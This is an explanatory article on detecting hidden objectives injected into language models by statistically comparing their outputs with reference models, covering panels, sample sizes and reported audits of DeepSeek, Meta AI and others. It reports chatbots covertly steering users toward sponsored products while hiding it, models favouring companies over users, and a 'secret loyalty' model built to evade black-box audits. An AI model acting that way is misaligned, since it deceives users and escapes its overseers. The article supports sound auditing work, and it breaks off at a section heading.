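# Detecting an injected hidden objective by comparing a model's outputs with a reference model

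## What an injected objective is and how it can be tested from outside

Many people now ask large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which product to buy or which treatment to consider. Whoever controls a model's training or serving can tilt its answers toward a product, a political figure or the company's own reputation without telling anyone. Such a tilt is an injected objective. Outsiders can rarely look inside a commercial model, but they can give the same prompts to it and to another model and compare the answers. The suspect model, as its provider serves it, is called the audited model, and the other is called the reference model.

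A language model produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one). At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible answers to each prompt, and repeating the prompt draws a new answer from that distribution. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) frames the audit as a comparison of two such distributions. P(y | x) is the probability that the reference model gives answer y to prompt x, and Q(y | x) is the probability that the served model does. The auditor uses samples from both to test whether P equals Q.

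A provider can move Q in several ways. Fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, changes the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. Reinforcement learning also changes the weights, by making answers that earn a high score more probable. A system prompt doesn't change the weights. It is text that the provider places before the user's message, usually out of the user's sight. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) describes another method, in which the provider adds a bonus to certain tokens just before the next token is drawn. The served probability of a token w is then proportional to P(w) · exp(λs(w)), where s(w) scores how well the token suits the hidden goal and λ sets the strength. If a brand name had a 5% chance of coming next, a bonus of about 0.36 would raise it to 7%, and every competing token could still be drawn. The paper shows that this method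 is feasible, but not that any provider uses it.

Existing models seem to favor a company over its users with little encouragement. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models in situations where the company's interest conflicted with the user's, and a majority favored the company in many of them. Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, recommended a sponsored product 83% of the time when it cost almost twice as much as the alternative.

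*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) provides the best starting definition for an auditor. It defines a secret loyalty as a measurable rise, relative to a baseline model, in the probability of outputs that favour a particular party (the beneficiary), occurring only under a certain condition (the activation condition). In the paper's experiment, the beneficiary was a politician, and the activation condition was evidence that the user held extreme views that would help the politician if the user acted on them. A commercial objective might have a much broader condition, such as any question about shoes. An injected objective is a shift of this kind that somebody deliberately built in and did not disclose to users.

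There are reported cases of injected objectives. *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) cites mental health support applications whose operators had prompted them to promote drug sales without telling users that this was advertising. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (Arbabi and Kerschbaum, 2026) collects press reports of DeepSeek-R1 censoring political topics related to China and of Grok avoiding or reframing misinformation-related material about people associated with its provider.

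### Bias, open policy and drift

Most differences between two models have nothing to do with a hidden goal. Ordinary training alone produces strong commercial preferences. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, asked 102 models about 42 categories of product and service. The models mostly answered Nike when told to name a running shoe brand, but Brooks when asked to recommend one. Parikh then followed three openly documented models through their training stages and found that the preference moved during preference optimisation, the stage that teaches a model which of two answers is better. The share of the recommended brand over the best-known one rose by 11 to 24 percentage points during that stage. Yet the training data for that stage contained almost no brands. In 260,000 pairs of answers for one of the models, the preferred answer named the recommended brand three times,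 so the data show no sign that anyone set out to promote particular brands.

National preferences appear in the same way. In *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek more than 2,000 questions and found that the two American models markedly favoured American entities, while DeepSeek was more balanced. An auditor who compared GPT with DeepSeek would therefore find that GPT favoured American firms more, even if no firm had paid for that preference.

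A policy that the provider announces, even a commercial one, is not an injected objective either. OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, for example, discloses that the company began testing advertisements in the United States on February 9, 2026. It states that the advertisements appear below the answer with a label, run on separate systems, and do not influence the answer. An outsider could test that last claim, and if the advertisements secretly did influence answers, that would be an injected objective.

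A model can also drift, meaning that it changes without anyone wanting that particular change. OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that had become so eager to agree with users that it endorsed hugging a cactus, according to Srivastav and colleagues. Cost-cutting can change a model's answers too, for instance when a host stores the weights at lower precision. Gao and colleagues checked 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that the outputs of 11 had a different distribution from those of the weights Meta had released. The test gives no reason to suspect a beneficiary behind any of these differences.

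### Why users do not notice

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) provides the best evidence that users cannot notice and report an injected objective. It describes two preregistered experiments (the design and predictions were fixed in advance) with 2,012 American eBook readers. Each participant picked one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495, using either an ordinary search page or a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models. The software secretly marked a random fifth of the books as "sponsored". Because the choice was random, a participant who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time, and the quality of the books cannot explain a higher rate.

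The researchers varied how strongly the system steered participants toward sponsored books. Afterwards, they asked participants whether they had noticed any steering and, if so, toward which books. The detection score is the proportion of the books a participant named that were sponsored, or zero if the participant noticed no steering.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
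| Search page, sponsored books placed first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books placed first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and a "Sponsored" label | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The 61.2% persuasion rate and the detection rate of under 10% come from different conditions. The chatbot persuaded less when it hid its purpose, though still about twice as well as chance. This concealed condition is the relevant one for an audit, and only 14.6% of participants in it reported any bias. Those who did were often right about which books the chatbot had pushed, so the problem was mostly that participants didn't notice the bias.

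The way the chatbots persuaded people helps explain the low detection. Praise for the sponsored book was nearly universal, but success was most closely associated with caveats about the other books and perfunctory descriptions of them. A reader can't see that a dull description would have been livelier if the draw had gone differently. The experiment covered one cheap product and a single session, so the exact percentages may not carry over to a product like insurance, but the low detection fits earlier work. *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested 179 people with a chatbot that wove product placements into its answers. Even with a disclosure on the page, 49.15% noticed no advertisements. Without a disclosure, participants found the answers with advertising more credible and helpful than answers with none.

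Expert readers face the same difficulty, because each answer may be defensible. Shryock (2026), in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*, reports on a study from Mount Sinai's medical school. Researchers gave 12 models 33 clinical cases, with or without a labelled drug advertisement before the case. The models chose the advertised drug in 35% of responses without the advertisement and 47.6% with it. The shift was often between appropriate treatments, so a doctor checking one such response would have found nothing wrong. The researchers found the effect by comparing 258,559 responses from the two conditions, which were identical except for the advertisement.

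### A small example: 5% against 7%

Suppose a chatbot asked for running shoes recommends one brand in 7% of its answers, while the reference model recommends it in 5%. Nobody could detect this difference by asking once, or even twenty times, but over a million such conversations it amounts to 20,000 extra recommendations.

The auditor does not know the two percentages and has only counts, say from 100 answers per model. A statistical test begins with a null hypothesis, an assumption that the auditor tries to reject. Here it is that both models are equally likely to name the brand. Even if that is true, the counts will seldom match. If both models name the brand 5% of the time, the audited model will lead by two or more mentions in roughly 31% of comparisons by luck alone. An auditor who reported a difference at every such lead would therefore have a 31% false-alarm rate, which is the chance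 of reporting a difference when there is none.

Requiring a lead of six mentions lowers the false-alarm rate to about 4%, within the 5% limit that Gao and colleagues and Arbabi and Kerschbaum both use. The stricter rule also lowers the test's power, which is the chance that it reports a difference of a given size when there is one. If the true rates are 5% and 7%, a lead of six or more appears in only about 15% of audits, so the auditor would usually miss this brand promotion. With 100 answers per model, no threshold gives both a low false-alarm rate and good power. A respectable test needs a couple of thousand answers per model.

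It also helps to have one number for how far apart two distributions are. Such a number is a divergence, and the most common one in this field is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler):

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln [P(x) / Q(x)]

The sum runs over all possible outcomes x. In the example there are only two, since an answer either names the brand or does not, so the divergence is 0.05 · ln(0.05/0.07) + 0.95 · ln(0.95/0.93), or about 0.0034 nats (the unit used with the natural logarithm). Identical distributions have a divergence of zero. The divergence roughly measures how much evidence a single answer from the reference model provides, on average, that it did not come from the audited model, which here is very little. If the audited model named the brand in 20% of its answers, the divergence would be 0.094 nats, nearly thirty times as much. Swapping P and Q in the original example changes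 the result slightly, to 0.0038 nats.

A small divergence does not prove that a model has no hidden objective, because it is averaged over the auditor's prompts, which may not activate the objective. Lamerton and Roger measured a divergence of less than 0.006 nats per token between their altered models and the originals on ordinary conversations. But in conversations that met the activation condition, the altered models encouraged the user to take extreme action for the politician about 70% of the time.

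### What the auditor can see

The example assumed that the auditor can only send prompts and read answers. This is black-box access, which is typical of most current third-party evaluations, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two deeper levels. Grey-box access opens a limited part of the model's internals. The form that matters most for comparing outputs is log-probability access, where the auditor also receives the probabilities that the model gave to some of its tokens. Where an answer is about to name a brand, such an auditor could read probabilities close to 5% and 7% directly instead of estimating them from thousands of sampled answers. White-box access is full access to the model, including its weights and internal activations (the intermediate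 numbers it computes while producing an answer).

### Difference, direction and intent

An audit by comparison can be used to find out whether the models differ, whether the difference favours someone, and whether anyone intended this. Each question needs different evidence.

A statistical test can show whether the models differ, with a known error rate, but the auditor must decide what counts as favouring someone. A brand count is only the simplest measure. There is no agreed standard of neutral behaviour to measure against, and Srivastav and colleagues point out that the line between helpful persuasion, personalisation and manipulation shifts with the user and the subject. With a reference model, the auditor can at least establish that one model favours a firm more than another does. Arbabi and Kerschbaum state that their baseline models need not be unbiased or correct, and that their method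 detects relative deviation in a chosen domain but does not determine whether a model contains intentional alignment.

Intent is even harder to establish, because different causes can produce exactly the same answers. Camargo proves this for any distribution Q that uses only tokens the original model could already have produced. Giving each token a bonus of ln(Q/P) turns the original distribution P into Q exactly, but a differently trained model with no bonus could serve the same Q. No number of answers can distinguish the two systems. Answers alone therefore cannot show which part of a system caused a tilt, and can hardly show what its builders intended.

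One of Parikh's results is a good test case. When asked to recommend an AI assistant, Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of their answers, while other companies' models named it in 15%. Anthropic may have decided to promote its own product, but it seems at least as likely that the difference is a side effect of training a model to know that it is called Claude. Parikh found that companies' models did not favour their other products, and Google's models recommended Google search and Chrome less often than other companies' models did. This is some evidence against a general policy of self-promotion, but it does not explain why Anthropic's models recommend Claude.

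## Choosing the reference model

The choice of reference model determines what an audit can find, because a difference in outputs can only come from something that differs between the two models. If the reference has the same weights as the audited model, training cannot explain a difference in their answers. A reference from another company differs in so many ways that almost any of them could explain it.

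### Five possible references

| Reference | What a difference points to | What the comparison misses |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights, run by the auditor | How the provider serves the model: a hidden prompt, a filter, extra training, a technical change | An objective already in the published weights |
| The same weights on another host | How either company serves the model | An objective in the weights, or a change that both hosts made |
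| An earlier version of the service | Something the provider changed in between | An objective present from the start |
| Another tier of the same product | Something the provider does for one group of customers | An objective common to all tiers |
| A panel of other providers' models | Anything peculiar to this model, including ordinary training | A bias that most of the panel shares |

Running published weights is the best option when they are available, because the auditor controls every setting of the reference model. But this can be impractical. Gao and colleagues note that Llama 3.1 405B is so large that most users can only access it through someone else's servers.

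Using another host is easier, but the auditor then depends on that host. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) measured commercial services for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and concluded that a model's name does not identify what a customer gets. Hosts differ in numerical precision, safety filters and the length of text they accept, and some may not serve the named model at all. *KBF* (2026), which identifies a model by the limits of its knowledge, checked eleven resale platforms and found that 12 of 42 offerings were inconsistent with the advertised model. Ten of the 12 were sold under the names of two expensive Claude models. Using at least two hosts therefore seems wise.

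Using an earlier version of a service as the reference shows what has changed. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) cites data in which DeepSeek's R1-0528, released in May 2025, was the company's most strictly controlled model up to then. An auditor who used the original R1 as the reference would have seen the tightening but missed the censorship already in R1. New versions also differ in ability and style, so a difference in outputs alone is weak evidence of an injected objective.

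Comparing service tiers is useful when the hidden objective applies to only some customers. If a provider let advertisers influence answers only for users who don't pay, the paid tier would be a reference free of that influence. The auditor would still need to make sure both tiers run the same model, since a larger model for paying customers would also cause differences in the outputs.

### Comparing a model with a panel

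Many leading commercial models have no published weights, so an outsider often has to use a panel. Arbabi and Kerschbaum describe a full procedure for this.

The auditor first chooses a panel of models, which should come from different companies and differ in design and training so that they are unlikely to share one company's policy. Every model gets the same questions under the same conditions. Arbabi and Kerschbaum used eight models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Command R+, Jamba 1.5 Large, Mistral Large, Llama 4 Maverick, Meta AI Chat, and DeepSeek-R1 twice, once from DeepSeek's website and once from AWS. In each test, they audited one model and used the other seven as the panel.

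Next, the auditor picks a domain, a subject on which the provider may have something to protect or promote. The method can confirm a suspicion about a domain, but it doesn't search for unsuspected ones. In the experiments, GPT-4o listed sensitive topics and then wrote open-ended questions of 10 to 30 words on each.

The form of the question can decide the result. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari et al., 2025) found heavy censorship when R1 was asked direct questions about China, but none when it was asked to summarise or translate articles on sensitive subjects. How an auditor selects questions also matters. The paper's set of 10,030 prompts includes only those that R1 censored. This suits a study of R1's censorship, but it makes R1's censorship rate on the set 100% by construction, so comparing that rate with another model's on the same prompts would exaggerate the gap.

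Arbabi and Kerschbaum then score the answers in two ways. One score comes from an embedding model, a separate program that turns a text into a list of numbers (a vector) so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. For each question q, the score is the audited model's average distance from the other models:

δ(q) = (1 / (K − 1)) · Σ [1 − cos(e, eₖ)]

Here K is the number of models, e is the vector for the audited model's answer, and the sum runs over the vectors eₖ of the other K − 1 answers. The distance is 0 when two vectors point the same way. A model's deviation score is the average of δ(q) over all questions, and it is meaningful only relative to the scores of other models in the same test.

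The other score comes from two judge models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Neither belongs to the panel, because a judge may favor its own answers. On the most detailed scale, a judge scores each answer from 1 (neutral and factual) to 10 (full censorship or refusal). The deviation on a question is the audited model's score minus the median of the panel's scores. If the panel's scores were 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 7, the median would be 2, and an audited model with a score of 8 would have a deviation of 6. The median suits this scale because the step from 2 to 3 may not be the same size as the step from 8 to 9. It also limits how much one unusual panel member can shift the reference. The overall score is the median deviation across all questions.

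Each score has its own test. For the embedding distances, the researchers use Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming that both groups vary equally:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m₁ is the audited model's average distance, m₂ is the panel's average when its members are compared only with one another, s₁² and s₂² are the variances, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of scores. The null hypothesis is that the audited model deviates no more than the panel members do. The p-value is the chance of a gap at least this large if the null hypothesis is true. The researchers reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05.

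Medians of judge scores have no such simple formula, so the researchers use a bootstrap. In each of 20,000 draws, they pick a new set of questions at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculate how far the audited model's median deviation exceeds the panel's. If the excess is zero or less in only a tiny share of the draws, it is unlikely to depend on a few unusual questions.

### What the panel found about DeepSeek and Meta

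The researchers asked 100 questions on topics sensitive in China, 100 on topics sensitive in the United States, and 50 on topics sensitive for Meta. Both pairs of similarly named models gave the same pattern:

| Questions | Model | Average distance: model / panel | p-value | Excess judge score: GPT-5.2 / Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | DeepSeek-R1, own website | 0.0561 / 0.0227 | 2.4 × 10⁻²⁸ | 6 / 7 |
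| China | DeepSeek-R1 on AWS | 0.0286 / 0.0318 | 0.9994 | −0.5 / 0 |
| United States | DeepSeek-R1, own website | 0.0296 / 0.0278 | 0.08 | 0 / 0 |
| United States | DeepSeek-R1 on AWS | 0.0274 / 0.0285 | 0.89 | 0 / 0 |
| Meta | Meta AI Chat | 0.0520 / 0.0272 | 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.75 / 2.5 |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | 0.0303 / 0.0344 | 0.99 | 0 / 0 |

The p-values in the table are for the embedding test. Three other embedding models led to the same conclusions about DeepSeek's website version and Meta AI Chat, as did both judges on scales of 2, 4, 7 and 10 points. The judges often disagreed about individual answers, especially on the 4-point scale, but a gap of six or seven points is too large for these disagreements to affect the conclusions.

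I would not take a p-value of 10⁻²⁸ literally.

The test assumes that the questions are independent, but they came in groups of ten on the same topic, and one model wrote them all. The bootstrap resamples the questions but not the seven models in the panel, so neither method accounts for the uncertainty from choosing those models.

The researchers also tested whether the method responds to an objective they had planted. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on answers to China-related questions. They mixed evasive answers from DeepSeek's website with answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so that the evasive ones made up 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training data. The deviation rose steadily with the evasive share and was detectable after a single pass through the data, which is good evidence that the scores track the strength of an objective. But even the weakest mixture was a quarter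 evasive answers, and refusals and slogans are easy to spot. The experiment therefore gives little evidence of whether the method would detect a subtler objective, such as a chatbot naming one shoe brand in 7% of its answers instead of 5%. The researchers also didn't train a version on Claude's answers alone, which would have shown how much deviation ordinary fine-tuning produces.

### Why the same weights make a stronger reference

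When DeepSeek's website version deviates from a panel, there are many possible explanations. DeepSeek may have trained the model on different text, in different languages, or with different ideas of a good answer. The AWS copy removes most of these explanations, because it has the same training and did not deviate. The cause is then probably something in how DeepSeek serves the model. *Six misconceptions about large language models* describes one such mechanism: 

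in the official app, filters on DeepSeek's servers watch the conversation and interrupt or overwrite answers on sensitive subjects. Nobody adds such a filter by accident, so this kind of difference also comes closer to showing intent.

Naseh and colleagues report a similar gap for Alibaba's QwQ-32B. When they ran the weights themselves, the model clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 prompts, while the official web version was much stricter.

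These comparisons assume that the official service runs the released weights. Outsiders cannot check this, and Meta AI Chat may run a version of Llama 4 with extra training. Meta would still be responsible for the difference in outputs, but the extra training could have caused it, rather than a filter or a hidden prompt.

Comparing R1 with a reference that has the same weights can't reveal an objective in those weights, because both models share it, and R1 seems to have one. Naseh and colleagues asked the released model 2,880 newly written questions on 96 sensitive subjects. On 66 of the subjects it censored all 30 answers, usually by replacing them with stock praise of China's position. This is hard to reconcile with the AWS copy's clean result. The two teams used different questions and may have used different serving settings, but neither paper establishes why their results differ. The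 AWS result is therefore good evidence that DeepSeek's website adds censorship, but it does little to show that the weights contain none.

An auditor should use both the panel and the bare weights as references when possible. If the service deviates from the panel but the bare weights do not, the cause is probably in the serving. If both deviate from the panel in the same way, the cause is probably in the weights, and the auditor still has to choose among the many explanations that a panel comparison leaves open.

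### Control topics and rotation

A panel comparison needs some protection against ordinary differences between models, such as a control topic in which the provider has no obvious interest. A model with an unusual style will tend to deviate from the panel on every subject, while a China-related objective should affect only its answers about China. DeepSeek's website version was close to the panel on American politics, so it passed this check.

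The other safeguard is to audit each of the eight models in turn, using the remaining seven as its panel. If the method penalised whichever model was being audited, other models would fail too. On the China questions, only DeepSeek's website version deviated significantly, and on the Meta questions, only Meta AI Chat did.

However, the embedding test flagged Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta AI Chat on the American questions, with p-values of 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ and 2.1 × 10⁻⁴. Neither judge found anything unusual in their answers, so Arbabi and Kerschbaum attribute these results to style. They recommend using the embedding test for screening and the judges for confirmation. If a panel member fails both, the auditor should remove it or audit it separately.

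Claude's excess distance was less than a fifth of the excess that DeepSeek's website version showed on China, but still highly significant, because a test with enough questions will detect even a trivial difference. *Relative Bias* (Arbabi and Kerschbaum, 2025), which uses an earlier version of the method, deals with this by setting a margin based on how much the panel members vary and checking whether the audited model falls outside it. The newer tests have no margin, so an auditor should look at the size of a gap as well as its p-value.

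Rotation can also hide a second model with a hidden objective. When the other seven models took their turns on the China questions, the panel's average distance rose from 0.0227 to about 0.032, mainly because the panel now included DeepSeek's website version. A milder objective could easily go unnoticed against that higher average. The simple remedy is to remove the model already found and rotate again.

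### When the reference misleads

Comparing outputs won't reveal an objective that the reference model shares with the audited model. Models from different companies can share an objective without any agreement between the companies, because developers often train models on other models' answers. After Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to a small Qwen model's training set of 1,000 examples, the model censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. A reference model trained on the audited model's answers could pick up an objective in the same way. This doesn't always happen, though. Six smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output censored at most 0.3% of the 10,030 prompts.

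Often there is no clean version of the model to compare with. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) notes that open weights make it easier to separate what DeepSeek trained into R1 from what it added afterwards, and that outsiders cannot see this boundary in a closed model. If every tier of a closed model has had the hidden objective since release, only comparison with a panel of other models can reveal it.

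The panel may be skewed. Arbabi and Kerschbaum warn that their models are mostly Western and that a panel of Eastern models could give different results. Rotation does not solve this, because models that share a bias will agree and look like a sound panel. For example, the American models that Rienecker and colleagues tested favoured American entities, so a more balanced model could look like the outlier in a panel of them.

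The US government used only American reference models in its evaluation of DeepSeek. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic, and found that the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives some of the underlying rates: DeepSeek V3.1 followed such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, against 2 to 3% for the American models. American reference models are adequate for this purpose because the score counts specific narratives rather than measuring how far answers differ from American ones. The comparison could not show whether the American models have a slant of their own.

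### Harmless causes of difference

Even with the right reference, many technical differences can look like an injected objective. One is quantization, which means storing weights at lower precision. Perplexity had retrained a version of R1 to remove its censorship. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) found that the 8-bit version of this model refused ten groups of politically sensitive topics, while the version at the original 16-bit precision refused none. Perplexity had been serving the 8-bit version to customers, and fixed the problem in April 2025.

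An auditor who compared Perplexity's service with the 16-bit weights would have found a large difference on exactly the topics where one would suspect political interference. A control topic might not have helped, since the refusals were concentrated on sensitive subjects. Yet Perplexity had been trying to remove such refusals. Rager and colleagues say their method cannot show whether a developer intended a refusal.

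Several other causes need matching or ruling out:

- Sampling settings change how often a model picks its favorite answer. At a temperature of T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If two brands compete for the next token at 60% and 40%, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 moves them to 69% and 31%. The leading brand gains nine points although nobody has promoted it.
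- A watermark makes certain tokens slightly more likely so that the provider can recognise its own text later. Gao and colleagues showed that a test on outputs can detect this change too.
- A system prompt may only set the tone or give the date. If the provider publishes it, the auditor can give the same text to the reference. Removing it from both sides is riskier, because the objective may be in the prompt.
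- Search tools let a chatbot draw on this morning's web pages, while a reference without them relies on its training. The auditor can switch search off for both or supply both with the same documents.
- Hardware affects rounding. Different chips, or different numbers of requests processed together, can tip a near-tie between two tokens, after which the rest of the answer may differ.
- The language of the prompt has to match. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that this Chinese open-weight model agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English.

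An auditor who cannot match a setting can accept more than one reference. Gao and colleagues compared each Llama service with Meta's weights at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision, and reported a difference only if the service failed both comparisons. With this rule, a service that matches either version triggers a false alarm no more often than in a single test. An auditor could add an 8-bit version in the same way, though each extra reference makes a real hidden objective somewhat harder to detect.

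## Working out how many answers are needed

The number of answers an auditor needs depends mostly on how far the injected objective moves the answers, which the auditor has to guess in advance. It is worth calculating this number before sending any prompts, because with too few answers the auditor will usually find no difference from the reference model, even if the provider has injected an objective.

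### How much evidence one answer carries

Suppose the auditor in the running-shoe example knows that the reference model names the brand in 5% of answers and that a model with the injected objective names it in 7%. An answer that names the brand is then 0.07/0.05 = 1.4 times as probable with the objective as without it, and an answer that leaves the brand out is 0.93/0.95 = 0.979 times as probable. These likelihood ratios multiply when the answers are independent, so 7 mentions in 100 answers give 1.4⁷ × 0.979⁹³, or about 1.46. That is very weak evidence for the objective, even though 7 mentions is what the objective should produce on average.

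By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the most powerful test for a given false-alarm rate is to report a difference when the combined likelihood ratio exceeds a threshold. Here the ratio rises with every mention, so the best test is to count mentions. The lemma assumes that the auditor knows both distributions, but in this case counting is the best test for any raised rate, such as 6% or 10%.

Logarithms turn the product into a sum. If the objective is present, the log of the ratio grows on average by the KL divergence D(Q‖P), which is 0.0038 nats per answer in this example. When the models are alike, the average value of the ratio itself is 1, so it can reach 20 at most 5% of the time. An auditor who wants a ratio of 20 therefore needs ln 20 ≈ 3.0 nats of evidence, which takes about 800 answers. The general rule is:

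n ≈ ln(1/error) / (KL divergence per answer)

This rule is only a rough guide. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*, work out when rules of this form hold. If false alarms and misses matter equally, the number of answers needed is proportional to ln(1/error) divided by the Hellinger divergence, another measure of the distance between two distributions. For small shifts, the Hellinger divergence is about a quarter of the KL divergence, so the two rules differ only by a constant factor. When the error rates are very unequal, the simple rule can be very inaccurate.

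### How a reward moves the rate of mentions

The shift from 5% to 7% has been arbitrary so far. A standard model of tuning shows where such a shift could come from. Suppose the provider gives each answer y to a prompt x a reward r(x, y), and also penalises the model for moving away from its original distribution P. Training then tries to maximise the average reward minus β · D(Q‖P), where β sets the strength of the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a widely used tuning method, derives the best possible Q:

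Q(y | x) = P(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of P(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. To prove the formula, let Q* be the distribution on the right-hand side. The quantity to maximise then equals β · ln Z(x) − β · D(Q‖Q*). Only the last term depends on Q, and it reaches its maximum, zero, when Q = Q*. Physicists call this form the Boltzmann distribution, and according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers on language models largely rediscovered it. Camargo's token bonus has the same form, but applies to one token at a time.

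Now let the reward be r for any answer that names the brand and 0 for the rest. If p is the original rate of mentions, the new rate q is:

q = p · exp(r/β) / (1 − p + p · exp(r/β))

The formula is simpler in terms of odds, because q/(1 − q) is p/(1 − p) multiplied by exp(r/β). Going from 5% to 7% raises the odds from 0.0526 to 0.0753, a factor of 1.43, so r/β is about 0.36, the same as for the token bonus.

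In this model, the objective makes all answers that name the brand more probable by the same factor, so an auditor can record only whether each answer names the brand without losing any evidence. Real tuning is more complicated. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats training as an attempt to approximate the tilted distribution, and a provider would probably also reward praise for the brand or dull descriptions of its competitors. Counting the answers that name the brand would miss those changes.

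### From 5% to 7%, step by step

The usual way to get a more exact number is to approximate the distribution of the observed rate with a bell curve. The auditor accepts a 5% false-alarm rate, wants 80% power, and looks only for an increase in mentions (a one-sided test). On a bell curve, 95% of results lie below 1.645 standard deviations above the average, and 80% lie below 0.842.

Assume first that the auditor knows the reference rate exactly. This is nearly true for someone who runs the reference model's weights and can sample from them almost without limit. With n answers, the observed rate has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). The threshold for reporting a difference is therefore 0.05 + 1.645 · √(0.0475/n). For 80% power, this threshold must equal 0.07 − 0.842 · √(0.0651/n). Solving for n gives:

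√n = (1.645 · √0.0475 + 0.842 · √0.0651) / 0.02 ≈ 28.66, so n ≈ 820

The auditor would expect 41 mentions in 820 answers if the models are alike and about 57 if the objective is present. The threshold is just above 51 mentions.

If the auditor has to sample both models, luck affects both counts and the variances add up:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² · (0.0475 + 0.0651) / 0.02² ≈ 1,740 per model

That makes 3,480 answers in total, more than four times as many as with a known reference rate. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a more general formula that reduces to this one when every answer comes from a separate, independently chosen prompt. Miller's version is for a two-sided test, which can also detect a fall in the rate, and would require about 2,210 answers per model. The one-sided figure is valid only if the auditor chose the direction before seeing the data.

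The earlier estimate of 800 was close to 820 partly by luck, because that rule doesn't account for power. Raising the power from 80% to 95% increases the exact figure to about 1,510, but the rule's estimate stays at 800. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using the bell curve with fewer than a few hundred data points, so an auditor with only 100 answers should calculate exact binomial probabilities instead.

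The same reward can be cheap or expensive to detect, depending on how often the model already names the brand. The table keeps r/β at 0.36 and assumes that the auditor samples both models:

| Rate without the objective | Rate with the objective | Answers needed per model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.14% | 81,000 |
| 1% | 1.4% | 8,200 |
| 5% | 7% | 1,740 |
| 20% | 26% | 550 |
| 50% | 59% | 390 |

For a small reward, the divergence is roughly ½ · (r/β)² · p(1 − p). This is largest when p is one half, so the best prompts are those where the brand is already a strong contender. The formula also implies that doubling the reward cuts the number of answers needed to about a quarter. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for small changes to a model in general, showing that the power of the best possible test depends on a single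 signal-to-noise ratio, which varies with the prompt.

All these figures hold only if the auditor can tell without error whether an answer names the brand. If a judge model labels the answers, its mistakes increase the number of answers needed.

### When the objective affects a tenth of the traffic

Suppose the provider applies the objective to a random tenth of conversations. The overall rate of mentions is then 0.9 · 5% + 0.1 · 7% = 5.2%, and the calculation becomes:

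n = (1.645 + 0.842)² · (0.0475 + 0.0493) / 0.002² ≈ 150,000 per model

The shift is ten times smaller, which would require 100 times as many answers at the same variance because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the shift. The variance is slightly lower, so the increase is 86-fold.

An objective that left an obvious mark would be much easier to detect. If every affected answer contained a slogan that the reference model never writes, 29 answers would give a 95% chance of seeing it. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) proves a general version of this contrast for services that secretly send some requests to a different model. If a fraction ε of requests is affected, the number of answers needed grows as 1/ε when the substitute's answers are easy to recognise and as 1/ε² when they are not. In experiments reported in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based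 Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) mixed answers from a compressed version of Google's Gemma 2 into those of the original, and detection became harder as the compressed model's share shrank.

An auditor who can guess which tenth is affected needs far fewer answers. If the objective applies only to customers who don't pay, 1,740 answers from that group are enough. But a provider may also choose which accounts are affected, and then 150,000 answers collected through one account could all be unaffected. Countering this kind of deliberate routing requires something other than a bigger sample.

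### Testing a thousand brands at once

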